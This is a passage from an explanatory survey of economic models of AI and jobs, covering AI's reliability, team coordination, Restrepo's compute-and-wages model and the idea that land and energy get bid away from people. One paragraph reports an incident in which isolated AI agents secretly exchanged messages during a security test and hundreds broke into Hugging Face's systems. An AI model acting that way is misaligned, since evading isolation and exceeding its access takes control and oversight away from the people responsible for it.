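Companies may also release work unchecked, which saves them money at once but leaves their customers and the public with much of the risk. How many checkers a company employs therefore depends heavily on what it must legally pay when something goes wrong. It could also have a second AI check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because AIs with similar training share blind spots. Their warning matters less where a program can test the result directly, as with a mathematical proof, and would matter even less if developers built checkers that failed in different ways.

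People may also be needed to answer for results, which is separate from checking them. A court can fine a person or take away their license even if an AI understood the case better. It is doubtful that this would provide many jobs, since one executive can sign for a million decisions. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guarantees for AI's work, much as insurers sell policies. Most of the income would go to those with enough money to cover the losses.

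Garicano shows that AI's effect on workers can depend heavily on whether jobs require a human. Suppose AI is so plentiful that compute costs nothing. If every job still needs some human act, such as a judgment, a signature or a physical step, human time is the only scarce input and all income goes to labor. Wages also become more equal, because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has an excellent free assistant. If the same AI can work alone, everyone who knows less than it does becomes unemployed. Those who know more handle the cases it can't solve, but fewer people can do so as it learns.

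Garicano uses radiology as an example of a job that still needs a person. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A year later AI beat radiologists on some tests, yet by September 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. Garicano attributes this to variation between real cases and the question of who is liable for a mistake. His most favorable case, however, assumes that every unit of output takes some human time. If regulators let one radiologist sign for ten thousand scans an hour, AI would still not be autonomous, but hospitals would need very few radiologists.

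### Slow organizations

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor have developed the best-known version of the argument from slow change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy, rather than to a rival species.

In his keynote, Narayanan argues that an AI's usefulness depends on its reliability as well as its ability. Suppose an AI gets 70 percent of its tasks right. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can leave those to it unsupervised, but if it fails at random, someone has to check all its work. Narayanan's team found that AI's accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while its reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

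Narayanan also divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone understands and takes responsibility for. Writing the code was only about a third of the work before AI. If AI did it instantly and for free, and the rest stayed the same, a team could do at most about 50% more work. Narayanan says that deciding and delivering are arguably growing as coding gets faster. His most striking example is translation, where AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

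Narayanan thinks a company could build a self-improving AI, and he expects AI to transform the economy eventually. He claims only that no event in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory: reliability, regulation, old computer systems and professional knowledge that nobody has written down. He expects overcoming them to take a couple of decades. He says his framework holds unless self-improvement or something like it makes the future very different from the past.

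Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organizations than on AI's abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They want better evidence on self-improvement and on the bottlenecks that would remain.

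Some of those bottlenecks would slow the economy without employing anyone. Narayanan points out that even a superintelligence would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. This is a good reason to doubt that it would cure cancer in a week. Trials would still need patients and time, but an AI could do the work of the doctors and statisticians who run them.

The evidence for slow change comes mostly from existing organizations, which have to replace old systems and reorganize staff. A new company can build itself around AI from the start. If it sells the same product for half the price, its older competitors may not have two decades to adapt.

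### Why a team can beat a more capable AI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and two economists model this competition between companies in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). Their model separates competence, or skill at particular tasks, from coordination, or the ability to work well with others. Competence makes a company of any size more productive. Coordination determines how large a company can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting interests outweigh the gains. Imas, Koh and Legg stress that the model's results are scenarios, not forecasts.

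The example has 14 people: six coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers with the reverse scores, and two coordinators who score 1 at both. The coordinators score 0.97 at coordination, and everyone else scores 0.75. A company's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and writing scores, which the weaker skill pulls down sharply. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team of half coders and half writers averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5, even though no member's skills have improved.

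A seven-person firm with three coders, three writers and a coordinator averages about 4.4 in both coding and writing. An AI that scores 3 at both is more competent than any one member of the firm, but a company of its copies also has a competence of 3, because every copy has the same weaknesses. With equal coordination, the human team produces almost 50 percent more per member. Tests that compare one AI with one person would not measure this advantage.

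However, the model includes only one type of AI. If developers trained one AI to code and another to write, AI teams could combine strengths in the same way, and people would lose much of this advantage.

Even when the human teams are better, AI lowers their pay. Before AI arrives, the 14 people form two seven-person firms made up of specialists (the coders and writers) and coordinators. Imas and colleagues then add what they call "minimal AGI", an AI that is about as good as the average person working alone but couldn't do all paid human work. Firms can run as many copies as they like for 1 each. All 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30.

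Wages fall because the AI companies sell the same product, so the people who make it are no longer scarce. If the human firms keep their old makeup, they are just as productive, with each still producing 91 units, but each firm's total pay drops from 27.3 to 18.7. The price of the product must therefore have fallen by nearly a third.

Next, Imas and colleagues raise the AI's scores above 9 on both tasks and leave its coordination unchanged. Specialists still work in a small separate market, and coordinators still work managing teams of AIs. But specialists earn 0.39, less than a tenth of their original wage, and coordinators earn 0.48. Either could get 0.25 without working for a company.

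Better coordination has a different effect. Output per member is competence, times the gains from dividing up the work, times

(1 + m)^(c − 1)

where m is the number of members and c is their average coordination. The gains from dividing up work level off as a company grows, so this last factor decides what happens to large ones. If c is 0.75, increasing 1 + m tenfold cuts the factor by 44 percent. If c is 1.1, the same growth raises it by 26 percent.

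The most productive size is 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1, which is 6 members when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. Once c passes 1, a larger company always produces more per member. In a large enough market, one giant company run entirely by AIs ends up producing almost all the output. People keep some jobs in small markets, where such a company can't use its size. Imas and colleagues note that regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity would probably stop a real company from growing without limit.

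AIs might cross the threshold because copies of one model can pass their entire working state to each other and pursue a single goal, whereas people forget things and also look after their own careers. They don't seem to have crossed it yet. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord (2026) that implies ten times as many AI agents produce only about three to five times as much, although the estimate ignores the value of finishing sooner. They also describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to exchange messages during a security test, and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents were not doing their assigned work, but it also shows that hundreds of agents can organize themselves without being asked.

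People could lose their jobs well before AI reaches the threshold. In another version, people can earn 1 outside these companies, so they won't work for less. When AI's coordination stays at 0.96 and its task scores rise from 3 to 3.4, a mixed company gradually replaces its specialists. When the scores stay at 4 and coordination rises instead, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only companies then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs, with no earlier fall in employment to warn of it.

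### What would survive continued self-improvement

Harder tasks offer people the least protection. If the brain's abilities are finite, an AI that keeps improving eventually matches them. Even if there are always harder tasks, q rises with the speed of AI progress. In Korinek and Suh's simulated economy, wages grow 12 percent a year when q is 6 percent. If self-improvement made AI progress four times as fast, q would be 24 percent and wages would collapse.

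Self-improvement could also help workers, because an AI that automates research makes the whole economy more productive. Korinek and Suh find that this can raise wages explosively even after people have become interchangeable with machines, since people would then earn what a machine's work is worth, and that value is rising. They expect fixed resources to stop this growth eventually. By then, wages would depend on the productivity of machines, with no tasks left that only people could do to protect their pay.

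Human teams would also lose their advantage. Imas and colleagues find that specialists still have some work when AI first surpasses people in both competence and coordination, but they explicitly leave out what happens if AI improves further. Nothing in the model guarantees that AI companies would keep needing people.

Slow adoption would give workers more time. How much more depends on whether AI has to enter the economy through existing organizations or can bypass them, and on how much AI can do to adapt those organizations itself. A delay of 20 years would help someone who is 50 now a great deal, but would be less help to a child starting school.

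Fewer people would be needed to check AI's work as AI became more reliable and better at checking. Legal requirements that a human answer for the result, and customers' preference for dealing with a person, could remain because neither depends on people doing the work better than AI. These two protections are the most durable of the group, but they depend on people keeping enough money to hire one another and enough political power to keep the laws in place.

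## The case that wages survive while labor's share of income vanishes

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, argues that people would still earn wages even if AI could do all work and customers no longer preferred a person. In his model, wages survive because the compute needed to replace people has other uses. But their pay stops growing with the economy, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

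Wages and the labor share have moved in opposite directions before. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019, because automation increased output by more than it reduced workers' share of it. They find that in all twelve industrialized countries they studied, labor's share is still above the level that would maximize wages. Below that level, a further fall would lower wages. This supports more automation at today's labor shares, but doesn't show that workers would do well with a share near zero.

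### What the model assumes

Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives and that compute keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work, he writes α for the compute an AI needs to match one person. With AGI, α is finite for every kind of work, though it may be very large.

"Compute" in the model also covers the energy and machines that AI needs for physical work. Korinek estimates in the lecture *The economics of transformative AI* that only 10 to 20 percent of the economy is purely cognitive work. Much of the model's compute would therefore have to include robots, which take longer to build than software takes to copy.

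Restrepo makes no exception for work that people prefer humans to do, either. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist were available at any hour, never tired and knew the patient perfectly, and whether parents would deny a sick child much better care because a machine provided it. In his view, enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so a preference for people makes α high but not infinite.

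Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ today, and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. His results require only that compute become very large compared with what human workers can do.

The model also has constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles the value of what the economy produces. Several of the objections to Restrepo's conclusions are objections to this assumption.

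### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo divides work according to whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work must expand, or become limitlessly valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His candidates include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, delivery and national security. Supplementary work can stay the same in quantity while the rest of the economy grows, without its price rising forever. He suggests this includes literature, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps his own field, academic economics.

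By "bottleneck", Restrepo means work that the economy needs more and more of, whether humans or AI do it. Some of his colleagues at the conference where he presented the paper thought it meant a step that AI can't yet do by itself, such as supplying a bank account number, as Benzell and Fradkin discuss in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast.

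Work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people would pay for a little more of it, however rich they become. This is a demanding condition. The formula economists use most often assumes a constant elasticity of substitution between tasks. Under that assumption, unless the tasks are perfect substitutes, the price of a task in fixed supply rises forever as output grows, so every task is a bottleneck.

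The condition also casts doubt on Noah Smith's hope that very rich patients would pay a human doctor $2,000 for an appointment. In this model, a human job is safe from AI only if its pay stops rising. If the price of appointments kept rising with incomes, it would eventually exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace the doctor, however high that cost was.

### Why AI and people don't each specialize

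In his slides on the model, *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo uses the example of bread and wine to explain why leaving some kinds of work to AI and the rest to people breaks down, even though comparative advantage seems to imply that arrangement.

Suppose there are 100 workers, and each can make one loaf of bread or one bottle of wine a day. A unit of compute can make ten loaves or two bottles a day. AI gives up five loaves for each bottle it makes and a worker gives up only one, so workers have the comparative advantage in wine. Customers always spend half their money on bread and half on wine.

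With 20 units of compute, AI bakes 200 loaves and people make 100 bottles. A bottle sells for two loaves, so each worker earns two loaves a day. With 50 units, AI bakes 500 loaves and each worker earns five a day. Up to this point, AI and people specialize as Smith expects, and more compute raises wages.

If AI made only bread after that, a bottle would sell for more than five loaves. But the owners of AI can make a bottle by giving up only five loaves, so they move some compute into wine, and the price stays at five. With 1,000 units of compute, AI makes 5,250 loaves and 950 bottles. The workers still make their 100 bottles and earn five loaves a day each.

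Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialize. If one country is much larger, it can make both goods and set their relative price, while the small one specializes in the good where it has a comparative advantage. In a world with abundant compute, people would be in the small country's position.

The same reasoning applies to any kind of bottleneck work. If only people did it, its supply could not keep up with the rest of the economy, and its price would rise until AI's owners found it worthwhile to have AI do the work. AI therefore ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to work alongside it. Some kinds of supplementary work may be done only by people.

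### From multiplying to adding

The formula in the first section multiplied labor by capital, so more of one made the other more productive. In Restrepo's model, labor and compute are eventually added together instead. The case in which all work is bottleneck work shows why.

For each kind of work, let L be the number of workers doing it, q the compute assigned to it and X the total amount done. Then

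X = L + q ÷ α

Multiplying both sides by α gives

α × X = α × L + q

The right side now counts workers and AI in the same unit, compute. Let Q be all the compute in the economy and H the compute it would take to replace all human work. Together, people and machines provide Q + H. Since AI does some of every kind of work, only this total matters, and with constant returns, doubling it doubles output:

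Y = A × (Q + H)

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, not the level of technology as in the earlier formula.

In the wine example, replacing a worker who makes a bottle a day would take half a unit of compute, so the 100 workers add the equivalent of 50 units. If they baked bread instead, each would save only a tenth of a unit. People add the most to output by doing the work that would take AI the most compute.

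When output came from multiplying labor and machines together, a new machine could make a worker more productive, as a tractor does for a farmer. Once their contributions are simply added, new compute raises total output without changing what the worker produces, just as a second farm next door leaves the first farmer's harvest the same.

### What people earn

Since a worker contributes as much as the compute that would replace them, a competitive market pays them what that compute would earn:

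wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

A winemaker whose work saves half a unit of compute earns five loaves of bread, because a whole unit could bake ten. If replacing an engineer took 20 units of compute, and each unit earned $3 an hour, the engineer would earn $60 an hour.

Under Hendrickson's rule, the same amount was the most a person could charge without losing a task to AI. Smith and his critics disagreed about how far the price of compute would fall. In Restrepo's model, it falls as compute becomes abundant but levels off at a positive value, A. Good uses for compute never run out, because additional AIs can spread across every kind of work, and more of each kind makes the others more valuable.

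That is true only if people always want more and no other input runs short. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automated production becomes extremely cheap while land, location and energy connections remain scarce. In that model, even a fixed stock of compute earns a premium only while demand exceeds the work it can do, so the premium may not last.

People who do supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than the formula gives, because if they earned more, replacing them with AI would be cheaper. A hotel receptionist might keep her job for decades because so many people can do it so cheaply that the compute is worth more elsewhere. Restrepo suggests the compute might go to fusion energy or defending the planet against asteroids. He expects jobs like hers to offer familiar and meaningful work, but not rising pay.

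Much of the value of sports and art comes from watching a human perform, so they seem like exceptions. Restrepo replies that they compete with AI-generated entertainment and that their value depends on culture. He says that Tom Brady, the American football star, would have been poor in Colombia. Even if everyone came to consider some art form infinitely valuable, only a few performers would get the rising wages.

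Workers as a group gain from AI in this model. To prove it, Restrepo imagines moving a representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what people like them did before AI existed. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to it, which equals their wages. If they could produce more in the zone than they had been earning, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high as what they could produce inside it.

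### How fast the labor share could fall

If labor earns A × H and total output is A × (Q + H), labor's share of income is

H ÷ (Q + H)

Restrepo estimates H by treating each person as a computer with the power of a human brain, for which he cites figures between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹⁶ each, roughly ten billion people total 10²⁶. (*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which describes the paper, gives 10¹⁸ for all human brains combined, but that is the top estimate for a single brain.) The table shows the highest share labor could receive at different levels of total compute.

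| Total compute (operations a second) | Brain at 10¹⁵ | Brain at 10¹⁶ | Brain at 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 99.99% | 99.999% | nearly 100% |
| 10²⁶ | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The top row doesn't describe the present, because AI can't yet do all work, and owners of land, buildings and machines receive much of today's income.

The world already has more than 10²¹ operations a second of compute. AI Impacts, the source of Restrepo's figure, estimated about 4 × 10²¹ in early 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, and the total had tripled in a year. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second at its peak, so 20 million of them could perform roughly 4 × 10²². If compute kept tripling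 every year, it would reach 10²⁶ around 2033 and 10²⁸ around 2037.

Those dates use the brain's compute to estimate how much an AI would need to do a person's job, which is the quantity the formula requires. An AI could need far more or far less than the brain uses. If it needed a thousandth as much, H would be 10²³, and compute would only have to grow about two and a half times to bring the ceiling down to 50 percent.

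With 10²⁸ operations a second of computing power and 10¹⁶ per human brain, output would fall by only half a percent if half of all workers stayed home. Restrepo's title, "We Won't Be Missed," refers to this small loss. Today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, and he thinks people get part of their sense of purpose from knowing they would be missed.

The results describe where the economy ends up but not how soon it gets there, so Benzell and Fradkin consider a period of 100 years after AGI. Benzell thinks there is a better than 90 percent chance that labor's share falls a long way, to perhaps 5, 10 or 20 percent, but a less than 10 percent chance that it falls below 1 percent. He sees about a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher than today.

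### What self-improvement does to wages

Restrepo assumes that α eventually settles at a final value for each kind of work, so his AI doesn't become more efficient forever. But his equations can show what happens each time it does. Suppose a new model needs k times less compute for every task. Each worker now saves k times less compute, but a unit of compute produces k times as much:

new wage = (k × A) × (compute saved before ÷ k) = old wage

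The wage doesn't change, however large k is. Labor's share falls, though, because the existing compute now does the work of k times as much:

labor share = H ÷ (k × Q + H)

Algorithms can improve very fast. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite research showing that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Another improvement of that size, applied to every task, would lower the ceiling on labor's share from almost 100 percent to about 10 percent without any new chips and without cutting anyone's pay.

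Uneven progress is more dangerous for workers. Suppose AI becomes five times better at making wine but no better at baking. A unit of compute now makes ten bottles or ten loaves, so a bottle sells for one loaf, and the winemaker's wage drops from five loaves to one. If AI had improved at baking instead, the wage would have risen to 25 loaves. People do best when AI improves at everything except their own work. But developers have a reason to improve AI at the work that still pays people well, because customers would save the most there.

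In the example, the wage can't fall any further because it is already down to the one loaf or one bottle a day that a worker could make before AI existed. If AI became even better at making wine, people would switch to baking, where they would now have the comparative advantage, and each loaf would buy more than one bottle. This floor exists only because a worker can always bake a loaf without needing an oven or wheat field that somebody else could use more profitably.

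Self-improvement may also speed up science. In Restrepo's extension of the model to research, discoveries multiply the output of both people and machines, so wages can keep rising even as labor's share of income vanishes.

### Whether compute will grow that far

Thompson and colleagues argue that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. The performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 percent a year around the turn of the century, but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips, which run most AI, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If the cost of automating a task falls too slowly, companies will stop buying more compute before AI takes over, and labor's share will settle above zero.

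Some of their evidence is already out of date. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether an AI can work out and apply unfamiliar rules, as a sign that some abilities might take many times more compute. The best AI had scored 16 percent on it, while people averaged 62 percent. But in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize, which runs the test, as reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

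Thompson and colleagues also mention a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year. Econlib's figures imply that the price of running a language model is falling much faster, by about 17-fold a year. But a company that installs a vision system must also pay to adapt it to its products and premises, and those costs may fall more slowly.

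Their doubts about compute are harder to dismiss. Epoch AI attributes the recent growth in compute largely to spending, which is approaching $1 trillion a year, and concludes that the leading developers' compute can't keep growing at its recent pace for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. That might happen if AI can do all paid work, but it would have to start before AI's builders run out of money.

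Thompson and colleagues also question whether constant returns describe what people want. As people get richer, they spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment. They may have enough of some things. They value others, such as the best house on the beach, because few people can have them. If people eventually had enough of most things that AI can make, compute might keep losing value instead of leveling off, and wages would fall with it.

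They also object that no amount of compute can replace an athlete, because audiences pay to see humans struggle. But they don't think this preserves labor's share of income. The economy can grow without limit even if AI does only some kinds of work, provided the remaining human work is supplementary.

### Who gains, and when

Restrepo's guarantee applies to workers' total earnings, not to each worker's pay, and it compares AGI with a world that has no AI. Thompson and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether workers would gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

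The bread and wine example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose AI has 1,000 units of compute but can't make wine. It bakes 10,000 loaves, a bottle sells for 100 loaves, and each worker earns 100 loaves a day. When AI learns to make wine, the wage drops to five loaves a day. That is still five times what workers earned before AI, but 95 percent less than they earned just before AI learned to make wine.

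Restrepo calls this an algorithm-binding transition, in which a lack of AI abilities limits automation and companies use each new ability as soon as it arrives. In a compute-binding transition, AI already has the abilities but there isn't enough compute to use them all, so wages move gradually and people have time to change jobs. Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like an algorithm-binding transition, and compares the workers who temporarily benefit from it to data center builders, who earn about 32 percent more than other construction workers.

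In Restrepo's compute-binding case, the price of compute only falls, but in the algorithm-binding case it can jump when AI learns to do new work. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year, as demand for coding and other agents grew. That fits the algorithm-binding case, though a few months of prices can't confirm it.

If nearly all income goes to compute, living standards depend on who owns the compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Many people own shares in these companies, often through pension funds, but Lichtenberg cites the head of the investment company BlackRock as saying that about 40 percent of Americans have no meaningful stake in financial markets. Restrepo suggests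 paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners' wealth could give them overwhelming political power, which they could use to block such policies or to pay workers less than their work is worth.

The owners of capital might not be human. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* criticizes economists for assuming that only people consume and that property rights will hold. An AI that owned capital could spend it on its own goals, and the economy could grow enormously without making any person richer. A property right is often just an entry in a database, which protects its owner only as long as a state can and will enforce it. Fradkin similarly complains that nobody is seriously worried about a future in which people are infinitely wealthy and have perfect control of their AI.

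Benzell adds that the model includes no machines or tools apart from compute. In reality, money spent on robots could have gone into equipment or training that makes people more productive. If investors always earn more from robots, human workers may end up with worse tools than they have now.

The zone without AI also needs land, energy and materials. Benzell and Fradkin compare the zone to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a living, but Benzell objects that a powerful AI might need the wood first. Restrepo agrees that his proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources just as they own their labor. A farmer who owns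 her fields would benefit, but a tenant's rent could rise by more than his wages.

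## The case that AI prices people out of land and energy

A tenant whose rent rises faster than his wages can lose his home even if he is better paid than ever. Some writers expect something similar to happen to most of humanity. AI needs land and energy, as people do, and if it can earn more from them, it or its owners can outbid people for both. This could happen without anyone breaking a law or intending harm, as long as the resource is sold in a market, its supply cannot grow, and one bidder keeps getting richer.

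### Robot industries as rival buyers

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in his book *Robot* that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, and would "incidentally" drive prices beyond human reach. For example, if two automated steelmakers bid against each other for electricity, everyone's heating would cost more. Moravec compared this to what happened when a land bridge formed between North and South America. Northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems crossed it and, in his telling, wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected robots to do the same to people. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

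But humans, unlike South America's marsupials, own land and can tax their competitors. Moravec himself thought this difference gave people "breathing room", because governments could tax robot industries and support people very comfortably, perhaps for a long time.

In an earlier essay, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), he worried about nearly the opposite problem, that automated factories would fill warehouses with goods nobody could afford. Robots don't buy haircuts or theater tickets, so as people lost their jobs in farming and manufacturing, less money would flow back to those who sell such services. The two predictions differ because goods become cheap if the industries hoard their income, while land and energy become expensive if they spend it on expanding. Reinvestment seems more likely to last, since a company that reinvests will outgrow one that doesn't.

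In a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world with many AIs and no single ruler. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he assumes that cheap substitutes for people arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong legal protection of property. Human pay then falls to about the price of the substitute, possibly below subsistence, and capital earns all the income. That income would be so large that a small fraction of it, given as charity or collected as tax, could support everyone who owned nothing.

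Bostrom's deeper worry is that the population of digital minds will grow until only the available resources limit it. A program can copy itself in minutes, and the kinds of minds that copy themselves most will make up a growing share of the total.

Whether people could still be supported then depends on who pays for the copies. Suppose a country gives every citizen, human or digital, an equal share of its land rents. A digital citizen that makes a million copies of itself collects a million extra shares, which leaves less for everyone else. Bostrom's solution is to make parents provide for their offspring from their own wealth. That would protect other people's savings, but tenants would still compete with a million more bidders.

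The summary also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects that machines will always complement somebody. He thinks people who work well with them will become extremely rich and hire others as coaches, companions and servants, at good wages. But these workers will need somewhere to live, so they will do well only if their employers' spending on them keeps up with what AI's owners spend on land.

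### Machines with a cost of living

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models people and machines in the same way. Both absorb resources to survive and multiply, and both supply labor. The model therefore treats a worker's lunch and a server's electricity alike, whereas economists usually count the first as consumption and the second as a business expense. People and machines each have a subsistence level, the amount of output that keeps their numbers steady. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow until their members have barely enough to live on. Korinek thinks people and machines could enter a Malthusian race for the same resources.

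The simplest version of the model, in the notation of the first section, is

Y = Wᶜ × (L + M)¹⁻ᶜ

Here W is a fixed stock of land or energy, and L and M are again human and machine work, measured in the same units. The exponent c is the share of output that goes to whoever owns W.

Imagine a valley where 1,000 people own the land in common. Each does one unit of work and needs one basket of goods to live. Let W be 1,000 and c be one half, as it might be in a farming economy. The valley produces 1,000 baskets, and everyone gets half a basket in wages and half in rent.

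Then someone invents a machine that does ten people's work and uses up one basket's worth of resources. The villagers keep adding machines until another one would produce no more than its own upkeep, which happens at 2,400 machines. Output is now 5,000 baskets, of which the machines use 2,400. Wages per person have fallen from half a basket to a tenth, but rent per person has risen from half a basket to two and a half, so each villager has 2.6 baskets instead of one. If someone else owned the land, the villagers would have only their wages, a tenth of what they need to live.

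Nobody in the valley profits from owning the machines, because competition has driven what the machines earn down to the cost of their upkeep. Restrepo expects nearly all income to go to the owners of compute, but in Korinek's model those owners gain only while compute is scarce, and the lasting gains go to whoever owns things that nobody can make more of. A pension fund full of AI shares could therefore miss the lasting gains.

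In the model, the economy doesn't need people as customers, because machines could produce goods solely for other machines. This also addresses Moravec's worry about full warehouses.

What happens if machines keep improving? Korinek concludes that both human wages and the human population eventually fall toward zero, unless at least one of three things is true:

- People keep all the property, and machines receive only their upkeep.
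- AI has no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
- Human labor remains essential to something that AI itself cannot do without.

AGI rules out the third almost by definition. The second is a strict form of Smith's condition that AI-specific constraints keep AI from competing with people. If AI can use ordinary farmland and electricity, the second fails too, and only ownership is left.

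In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz describe how such a race might unfold. At first, AI mostly needs things like silicon, which few people care about, so humanity as a whole gains a great deal from trading with it. Land and energy become expensive only later, as AI multiplies. More and more couples may then decide that they can't afford the space and schooling for another child, until the population shrinks, perhaps without anyone starving. If Korinek and Stiglitz are right about the order, we could learn little about how the race ends from a long period of cheap goods and rising incomes.

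### Barnett's formula with land in it

Matthew Barnett gave the best-known recent version in 2025, in the Epoch AI article that supplied the first section's wage formula. He adds land, W, as a third input:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

The three exponents add up to 1, so an exact duplicate of the Earth, with all its workers, factories and fields, would double output. But investment can't duplicate the land. If labor and capital double and land doesn't, output less than doubles, and each worker adds less than before:

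wage = a × A × Kᵇ × Wᶜ ÷ L¹⁻ᵃ

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that AI multiplies the supply of labor by 1,000. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to 1,000 to the power of −0.4, or about 6 percent, of its original level. If capital also grows by a factor of 1,000, the exponent is −0.1 and the wage falls to about half its original level. Doubling the level of technology, A, then restores it. The table also shows how the rent on a piece of land changes.

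| What grows | Wage afterwards | Land rent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labor × 1,000 | 6% | × 63 |
| Labor and capital × 1,000 | 50% | × 500 |
| Labor and capital × 1,000, technology × 2 | 100% | × 1,000 |
| Labor and capital × 1,000,000, technology × 2 | 50% | × 500,000 |

In the third row, workers can buy as many goods as before. But better technology raises wages and rents in the same proportion, so how much land a day's pay will rent depends only on how much labor there is per acre. If a nurse used to spend a tenth of her wage on the ground under her home, renting that ground would now cost 100 times her wage.

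She might still eat well, because better technology can also get more food from an acre. Barnett's formula doesn't show whether she would, because it treats everything the economy produces as one good. The result also depends heavily on c. If land's share were 1 percent instead of 10, a thousandfold increase in labor and capital would lower wages by only 7 percent.

Barnett thinks innovation will probably keep wages from falling at first, because more AIs mean more researchers. If labor and capital both triple every year, as the world's compute recently has, and c is 0.1, wages fall by about 10 percent a year unless technology improves by about 12 percent a year. Technological progress that fast would be extraordinary by historical standards, but millions of AI researchers might make it possible.

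He doesn't think it can go on forever, because physics limits how productive anything can become. Even 1 percent growth a year would make the economy about 10¹²⁹ times as productive after 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He thinks we are still a long way from the limits, but that once innovation slows, each additional AI lowers wages, much as each additional peasant did before the Industrial Revolution. Self-improvement could make that slowdown come sooner. If technology could improve only a thousandfold in total, growth of 12 percent a year would reach that limit in about 60 years.

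Wages could then fall further than Malthus thought possible. When only people worked, a wage too low to live on reduced the number of workers until pay recovered. But if an AI can do a person's job for four dollars a day in energy and hardware, it is profitable to add AIs until the job's wage falls to four dollars, even if a person needs fifteen to live on. The lowest possible wage is the upkeep of an AI, adjusted for how much more or less work it does than a person. Barnett expects AI to need less energy than people for the same work, partly because people did not evolve for office work and get tired and distracted.

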